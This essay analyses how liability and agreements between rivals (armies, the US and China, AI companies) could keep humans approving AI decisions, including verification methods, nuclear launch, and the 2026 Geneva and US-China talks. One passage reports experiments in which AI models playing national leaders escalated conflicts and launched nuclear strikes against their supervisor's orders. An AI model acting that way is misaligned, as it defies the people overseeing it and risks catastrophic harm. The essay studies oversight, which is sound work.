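Liability puts little pressure on armed forces. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Some of the victims' families sued the US government and companies that made the ship's weapons system. An appeals court rejected the claims in 1992 because American law does not allow suits over the military's combat activities in wartime. The government later paid the families $61.8 million without accepting legal responsibility. Foreign courts usually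 can't hear such claims either, because international law gives states immunity for what their forces do in war. An army may still want to avoid killing civilians, but for reasons other than the threat of damages.

### A human who takes the blame

Liability can give a firm a reason to employ a person who protects the firm and nobody else. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over, protecting the technology and the company behind it.

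In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona. The safety driver had been looking away from the road, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, although it had cut the crew in each car from two to one shortly before the crash and investigators criticised how it supervised its drivers. The driver shared the blame, because she could have prevented the death by watching the road, but Uber had given her a monotonous task at which people predictably lose attention.

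Having an ordinary employee review AI decisions does less to protect a company from damages, because an employer usually has to pay for its employees' negligence. Companies are more likely to be able to shift liability to a reviewer who is an independent professional. Suppose a clinic pays an outside doctor to sign 400 AI reports a day, which leaves her a little over a minute for each. If she misses a tumour, the patient may sue her and her insurer rather than the clinic, in which case adding a human reviewer has lowered the clinic's own liability.

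Courts could prevent nominal review, in which a person signs off on an AI's decision without time to check it, by asking who decided how much time the reviewer had. If a clinic set a workload that made it impossible to read scans carefully, the clinic should pay when the reviewer misses a tumour. Treating the reviewer's signature as proof of care would encourage clinics to buy nominal review, because the signature would protect them from liability.

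### When the AI does better alone

Liability gives firms a reason to choose whichever arrangement causes the least harm, which may not include a person. The reviewer who corrected 60% of an AI system's mistakes but overturned 2% of its correct decisions did more harm than good once the AI was accurate enough. If the AI gets 1% of 10,000 decisions wrong, she corrects 60 of the 100 mistakes and adds 198 new ones. At $1,000 in damages for each mistake, her work costs the firm $138,000 on top of her wages. Doubling the damages would double the $138,000, so stricter liability gives the firm a stronger reason to dismiss her.

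If accuracy is all that matters, the firm should dismiss her, or at least show her only the cases where she improves the result. But courts should be careful with averages. Her 198 mistakes might cause only minor delays, while the 60 errors she corrects could include a few disasters. An AI system can also repeat one mistake across thousands of decisions before anyone notices, and past claims may not include such an event.

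People also value consultation for reasons other than accuracy. A worker facing dismissal may want to explain herself to somebody who can change the decision, even if that person is no better than the AI at judging her case. Citizens may think that only a person should send someone to prison or order a killing. Those who worry about gradual disempowerment want people to keep control of institutions even if machines would make fewer errors.

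Liability for errors gives a firm no reason to keep consulting a human reviewer who prevents no harm, because consulting her does not reduce the damages it pays. If she adds errors, consulting her increases them. In both cases, even a firm that pays for all the harm it causes will stop consulting her.

The law would instead have to make companies pay for leaving out the human. It could entitle people to a fixed sum whenever a company makes a decision about them without a human hearing them, even if the decision was right. Illinois already has a similar law for biometric data. A company that carelessly collects someone's fingerprints without consent can owe that person $1,000 without proof of actual damage. Suppose a lender spends $15 on a human hearing for each refusal. If a fifth of the applicants refused without a hearing each claimed $100, skipping the hearing would cost the lender $20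 on average, so it would hold the hearing unless skipping it brought in more than $5 of extra business per refusal.

A rule that made lenders liable for not providing human review, whether or not the applicant was harmed, would bring back the problem of nominal review. Courts would need to check that the applicant had spoken to someone with the time and authority to change the decision. That reviewer might also overturn some correct decisions, and legislators would have to accept those errors. They could limit them by letting the reviewer only correct facts and consider circumstances the AI had not taken into account, and by requiring written reasons for overturning a decision.

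## Agreements between rivals to keep humans involved

No court or regulator can punish hostile armies for dropping human approval. Rivals can still agree to keep consulting people, and the agreement may last if each side would lose more than it gained by breaking it. This depends heavily on how soon the other side would find out.

### When rivals keep an agreement

In the two-firm game, both firms stop consulting people and earn 44 each, although they would earn 48 each if both continued. This result assumes that they compete only once. Suppose instead that they compete every year, and that each keeps consulting people until it discovers that the other has stopped, then stops for good.

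A firm that breaks the agreement gains a + c − sH, or 4, in every year before its rival finds out. After that it earns 44 instead of 48, so it loses sH − c, also 4, in every later year. Whether cheating is profitable overall depends on how much the firm values later profits. Economists describe this with a discount factor, δ, the value today of 1 received next year. With δ at 0.9, a loss of 4 next year counts as 3.6 now, and the same loss a year later counts as 3.24.

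If the rival takes k years to find out, cheating brings in 4 × (1 + δ + … + δ^(k−1)) and costs 4 × (δ^k + δ^(k+1) + …). Cheating therefore doesn't pay when

δ^k ≥ (a + c − sH)/a.

The right side is 4/8, or 0.5. δ has to be at least 0.5 if the rival finds out after one year, and at least 0.84 if it finds out after four.

Ordinary firms could meet this condition fairly easily, since at δ = 0.9 the agreement holds even if cheating goes undetected for six years. But the discount factor must also reflect the chance that the contest will end. If there is a 50% chance each year that one side wins for good, δ falls from 0.9 to 0.45, and the agreement fails even if the rival discovers cheating after only one year. If both sides know which year will be the last, neither has a reason to consult people in that year, so neither has anything to lose by cheating the year before. The same reasoning applies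 to every earlier year, so the agreement fails from the start. AI developers who expect one company to gain a permanent lead soon are close to this position.

A larger prize also makes the agreement harder to keep. If a is 20 instead of 8, δ must be at least 0.8 with a one-year delay and 0.95 with a four-year delay. If the firms bear only 5% of the harm, neither wants an agreement, so no discount factor is high enough to sustain one.

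Ending the agreement for good after one breach is also risky, because a rival may mistake an accident for cheating. If an army's drone attacks the wrong target, outsiders may not know whether a person approved the attack. A temporary suspension can be enough to deter cheating. With δ at 0.9 and a one-year delay, a firm that cheats gains 4 and then loses 6.84 if its rival stops consulting people for two years before returning to the agreement.

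Armies compete for security instead of profit, but the same reasoning applies. In peacetime, an army gains little by secretly removing human approval, because there are no battles to win. It gains more once a war starts, and by then each side may care more about surviving the next month than about what its enemy will do in later years. Such agreements will therefore probably hold better in peacetime than in war. They could still be useful, since a mistaken attack in peacetime could start a war.

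### What a rival could check

Arms control agreements have usually relied on physical differences that inspectors can measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads.

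A drone that waits for human approval and one that doesn't may differ only in software. Nobody can measure this difference from outside, but a rival could look for indirect signs:

| Check | What it could show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of decisions | Who approved each attack, and how long they took | Attacks that nobody recorded, and false entries |
| Communication links | Whether a weapon is able to ask a person | Whether it waits for an answer |
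| Staffing | Whether there are enough reviewers for the number of attacks | Whether they examine what they approve |
| Military exercises | Whether units train with human approval | What they would do in a war |
| Inspection of weapons | Whether the installed software requires approval | Software that the army installs afterwards |

Logs would be the most informative evidence if a rival could trust them. An army could publish a short code calculated from each day's log. The code would reveal nothing about the contents, but it would no longer match if anyone later changed the log. After a disputed attack, the army could show investigators the relevant entries. The code would expose later changes to the records, but the army could still leave some attacks out of the log from the start.

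Nobody can approve a drone's target during flight if the drone has no radio or cable. An inspector who finds such a drone knows that the pilot must choose the target before launch or leave the choice to the drone. If the drone has a radio, the inspector learns very little about whether a person approves its targets.

Inspectors can identify the worst cases from staffing levels. If an army attacks 10,000 targets a day with only 20 reviewers working eight-hour shifts, each target gets less than a minute of a reviewer's time on average. But an army with plenty of reviewers may also hurry them, which an inspector would not notice by counting them. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes to military AI, notes that time pressure and complexity may make human oversight "more formal than meaningful".

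Another problem with inspection is that armies can change software quickly. The New START treaty let the United States and Russia inspect each other's nuclear forces on site up to 18 times a year. These inspections were useful partly because adding warheads to hundreds of missiles takes a long time. But an army could install new software on a thousand drones overnight, soon after the inspectors left.

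Even an unreliable check can help sustain an agreement. In the two-firm game, if an inspection has a one in ten chance of catching a cheat each year, the agreement holds only if δ is at least 0.91. If the chance is one in two, 0.67 is enough. Several weak checks could therefore achieve more together than any one alone, provided the same trick doesn't defeat them all.

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) is fairly optimistic about checking agreements on AI development. Training the most capable models takes thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors could examine. Baker thinks that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those nuclear arms control has overcome. That preparation includes developing affordable ways to check hardware without exposing secrets, and setting up an initial inspection system that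 governments could quickly complete once they had the political will. This is more encouraging for agreements about the pace of AI development than for agreements about human approval, because the software that picks a drone's target can run on a chip inside the drone.

The Biological Weapons Convention is a less encouraging precedent. It took effect in 1975, but its members have never agreed on a formal system of verification. Fujimoto and Benz attribute this to the number of governments and companies involved, the spread of research skills around the world, and the peaceful uses of most of the research. They expect military AI to be even harder to verify. The Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining the convention, and Russia did not admit this until 1992. With the payoffs in the two-firm game, a state that could cheat for 17 years would comply only if δ were at least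 0.96.

A government that wants to reassure its rivals may have to reassure them about its companies too. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how a state could show that it will use powerful AI with restraint, points out that the American military already buys AI from private developers. It also cites evidence that Chinese military researchers connected the achievements of Google DeepMind, a private company, with wider American capabilities. A promise by the Pentagon alone might therefore not reassure China much.

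### Nuclear launch

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The following month, the United States passed a defence act that says, as a statement of policy, that the use of AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The act doesn't give other countries a way to check whether the United States follows this policy.

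Rivals could probably agree more easily to keep humans involved in nuclear launch than in any other military decision. Governments make this decision so rarely that consulting a person is almost no burden. A missile fired from another continent takes about half an hour to arrive, and one from a nearby submarine may take ten to fifteen minutes. That is little time, but far more than a ship's crew has against an incoming missile. Countries with nuclear-armed submarines at sea can strike back after an attack, so they don't have to launch first to keep that ability. In the two-firm game, this means a and c are both small.

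The harm from a mistaken nuclear launch would be enormous, and much of it would fall on the country that launched. Suppose a warning system reports a false attack once every ten years, and the chance of a real attack is one in 1,000 each year. The system will report about 100 false attacks for every real one. A country that launched automatically would almost certainly start a nuclear war by mistake.

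A government that understands this should keep a person in charge even if its rivals don't. The Soviet Union apparently did so at the height of the Cold War. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes how Soviet officials considered a fully automatic system for retaliating if an attack killed the country's leaders, but instead built Perimeter, which left the final decision to officers in a deep bunker. Neither side therefore seems to have given up much in the 2024 statement, which makes it weak evidence that rivals can agree to give up an advantage.

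The statement also leaves out decisions that come before a launch. Fujimoto and Benz describe the case of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose job was to notify his superiors of incoming missiles. In September 1983 a computer reported five American launches. Petrov correctly judged that it was a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds. He did not decide whether to use nuclear weapons, so a rule that covered only that decision would have let the Soviet Union replace him with software.

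If software had passed the alarm on, Soviet leaders would still have had the final say, but only minutes to decide. A president could be in a similar position if one AI system assessed the warnings and another prepared the options. Fujimoto and Benz report that the Pentagon's plans for a faster command network, in which AI organises and analyses incoming information, also cover nuclear command and communications. An outsider could not easily tell whether a president still had independent advice.

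Broader nuclear agreements have also weakened. New START expired in February 2026. On 19 November, the presidents of the United States, China and Russia declared that a nuclear war must never be fought and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks but set no date. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

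### What Trump and Xi agreed

The United States and China have since discussed human control over other military decisions. In September 2026 they agreed to hold talks on AI and create a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' nearly identical announcements. Before the next meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the countries to share methods for testing advanced models and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

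Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced what seems to be the main result so far. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that both sides agree "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

It is unclear how firmly China has accepted this. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese state news agency's account of the meeting, says Xi called for AI to remain under human control but does not mention military operations. Xi may well have agreed to what Bessent described, but if the two governments later disagree about what they promised,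 neither will have a text to cite.

Bessent also described the agreement in two ways. At one point he said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". Both countries would have trouble keeping that promise, since a ship's automatic guns can fire at a missile without human approval. His narrower version, about launching major operations, would be much easier to keep. But like the Pentagon's assurance about "critical operational decisions", it would allow machines to choose every target once a general had approved the operation.

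Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants to use AI to act faster than its opponents. He warned that commanders under pressure could rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions people must make. He also said researchers still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. The two sides could usefully develop such scenarios together in the dialogue, because neither army would have to reveal how its weapons work.

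The incident channel could also help keep an agreement going. If a Chinese drone attacked an American ship because of a software fault, a quick explanation might persuade the United States not to treat the attack as deliberate. Fujimoto and Benz doubt that such explanations will always be convincing, because AI systems can fail in ways their operators don't understand. A country could also blame software for an attack it had ordered. The channel would probably be more useful if the two sides agreed beforehand on what evidence to share, such as the log of the weapon's last few minutes.

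Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng set up the dialogue. Both deal mainly with the economy. They can promise that humans will stay involved, but military officers would have to define what this means for a missile battery or a group of drones, and let the other side check.

### Why a state might want its enemy to keep humans in charge

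Fujimoto and Benz suggest that the best form of arms control might be for each country to insist that its adversaries keep human control over their forces. They argue that even if a country distrusts its adversaries' officers, fully autonomous weapons would be more dangerous, because they might pursue military goals without any human compassion.

Each side has good reason to want its rival to keep humans involved. An officer can refuse an order, or doubt an alarm as Petrov did, and diplomats can try to persuade the people who command an army. Consulting people also slows an enemy down, which makes it less dangerous in a fight that depends on speed. In the two-firm game, a firm earns 8 more if its rival consults people, whether or not the firm does so itself, and it also avoids any harm that the rival's mistakes would have caused it.

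However, this doesn't give a country any reason to keep its own humans in charge. In the game, a firm does best when only its rival consults people. A country might likewise want human control over its enemy's weapons while secretly removing it from its own. To get the enemy to keep humans in control, it has to offer the same in return, and the enemy has to be able to check.

The suggestion is still useful because it shows that both sides have something to trade. Some governments may already think that their autonomous weapons are too unreliable to use without human approval. They could promise to keep that approval without giving up much, and they would face a less dangerous enemy in exchange. The promise becomes harder to keep as the weapons improve, so an agreement may be easier to negotiate now than in ten years.

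A state might also prefer its enemy to use unreliable autonomous weapons if it knows how to fool them, for example by using decoys to make enemy drones waste ammunition. But a weapon that is easy to fool might also attack a school or a neutral country, so this seems a poor reason to reject an agreement.

Fujimoto and Benz cite experiments in which AI models played national leaders. In one, all five models tested tended to escalate conflicts, sometimes suddenly. In another, some more recent models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. From this they conclude that nobody could realistically enforce an arms control agreement if armies used such models today, because there is no way to verify how an advanced model will behave.

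This conclusion seems too strong for an agreement about human control. The experiments used simulated crises and models that are now old. More importantly, if a model can only make recommendations and an officer has to act on them, inspectors have to check that the officer can say no, not predict everything the model might do. The worry is more serious if the model also controls what the officer sees, since she could approve an attack because of a false report. An agreement would therefore have to give her an independent source of information as well as the power to refuse.

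### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

More than a hundred governments belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. They have discussed autonomous weapons for over a decade. At a conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026, they gave a group of government experts two more years to develop an international instrument on such weapons. In 2028 the experts are to recommend whether it should be legally binding.

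The wording of the mandate was itself a compromise. Yeni Şafak reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop". The main positions were as follows:

- The United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement.
- Britain joined the consensus on preparing an instrument, after previously taking the view that existing law was enough. UA.News' *Britain backs UN document on autonomous weapons development* reports that Britain still wants "context-appropriate" human involvement, its existing standard, and that the experts will consider whether the law needs to change.
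- Most of the states that took part wanted binding rules. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporters midway through the conference, as the title of Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* says. In October, 163 states had supported a call in the United Nations General Assembly to negotiate an instrument.

The convention works by consensus, so a few governments can block what most others want. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Anews reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the new mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down. Both descriptions seem fair. The experts can build on the elements of a possible instrument that they had already agreed on, but the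 states with the most advanced weapons have not promised anything.

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. It doesn't propose a general rule that a person must approve every attack. This makes the proposal less strict about consultation but perhaps easier to enforce. If an army says that its autonomous drones attack only tanks, investigators who repeatedly find that the drones have killed people on foot have reason to suspect a breach. To prove it, they would still have to show that no pilot chose the targets. Anews notes that public information often doesn't establish how far humans were involved in a particular attack.

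Supporters could try to negotiate a treaty in the General Assembly, where the United States and Russia have no veto. Supporters of a landmine ban took a similar route in 1997, negotiating a treaty outside the same convention after talks under it failed to produce a ban. Most countries joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not. In 2025, five members that border Russia (Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland) announced that they would leave because of the threat from Russia. They left even though most other members stayed, which suggests that a treaty without the main rivals may lose the members most exposed to those rivals.

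The ban on blinding lasers has done better. Governments adopted it in 1995, before any army had come to depend on these weapons, and the United States, Russia and China all joined. An army gained little by blinding soldiers when it could attack them in other ways. Landmines were always more useful than that to a country with a long border to defend. Autonomous drones that keep working when the enemy jams their radios seem closer to landmines, and armies already use them. The major powers might more easily accept a ban on weapons that hunt individual people than one that also covered weapons aimed at tanks, ships and missiles.

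### Agreements between AI companies

Companies have some advantages over armies in keeping an agreement. They can't destroy one another overnight, a court can enforce their contracts, and employees may report a breach. But a company that expects to gain a permanent lead within a year or two has less to fear from retaliation, and several companies rather than two have to cooperate.

Some people in the industry want a common limit on speed. Support for one, including the AI company employees' appeal to the US government, has become more public since the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July 2026. VOA reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay on 22 November opposing a "handover" of society to AI. Such statements show that many insiders would welcome an agreement, but they don't bind any company.

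Dario Amodei of Anthropic made more specific proposals in his September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace, and for global cooperation. Anthropic committed to hosting evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged that his company would do the same.

The evaluators could shorten the time it takes to discover a breach. Suppose a company secretly lets AI agents change its training methods without human approval. Rivals might notice only when it released a surprisingly good model a year later, whereas an evaluator working inside the company might notice within a month. Early discovery would help sustain an agreement only if the evaluator could tell the other companies or the government. A company would reasonably want to keep its research secret, so she might report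 only whether it had kept the agreement.

Later that month, six American companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. No court can enforce it, but rivals may sometimes be able to enforce an agreement themselves by responding to a breach, as players can in the repeated game. To do so, they need a clear rule and a way to find out who has broken it. A promise to have internal controls is too vague, because a company could keep it without having a person approve important decisions. A promise that two named employees will approve every large training run would be much easier to audit.

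Competition law could prevent the companies from going further. American law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise to delay new models could look like an agreement to restrict supply. Good intentions might not be a defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. The court held that it was up to Congress to decide whether competition in a market was harmful.

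There are good reasons for this rule. In 1969 the US government accused the major carmakers of agreeing to delay pollution controls, and they settled the case. AI companies could likewise describe an agreement as a safety measure when its main effect was to keep prices high or shut out a new competitor.

Antitrust law still lets companies lobby together for a rule that binds them all. Each can also adopt a safeguard independently and hope that others copy it, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with the evaluators. Companies can also ask the Justice Department whether it would object to a proposed agreement. An agreement to share evidence about dangerous failures, or to have auditors check human approvals, would probably be easier to defend than one that set release dates. Congress could also exempt specific safety agreements and have an official supervise them.

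An agreement among American companies would not bind Chinese developers, which gives the companies and the US government an argument against slowing down. Bessent said in November that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. That week the US government tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. If the restrictions preserve a large lead, American companies can keep people involved in more of their decisions without falling behind. But Chinese developers trying to catch up may conclude that doing so would slow them down too much.
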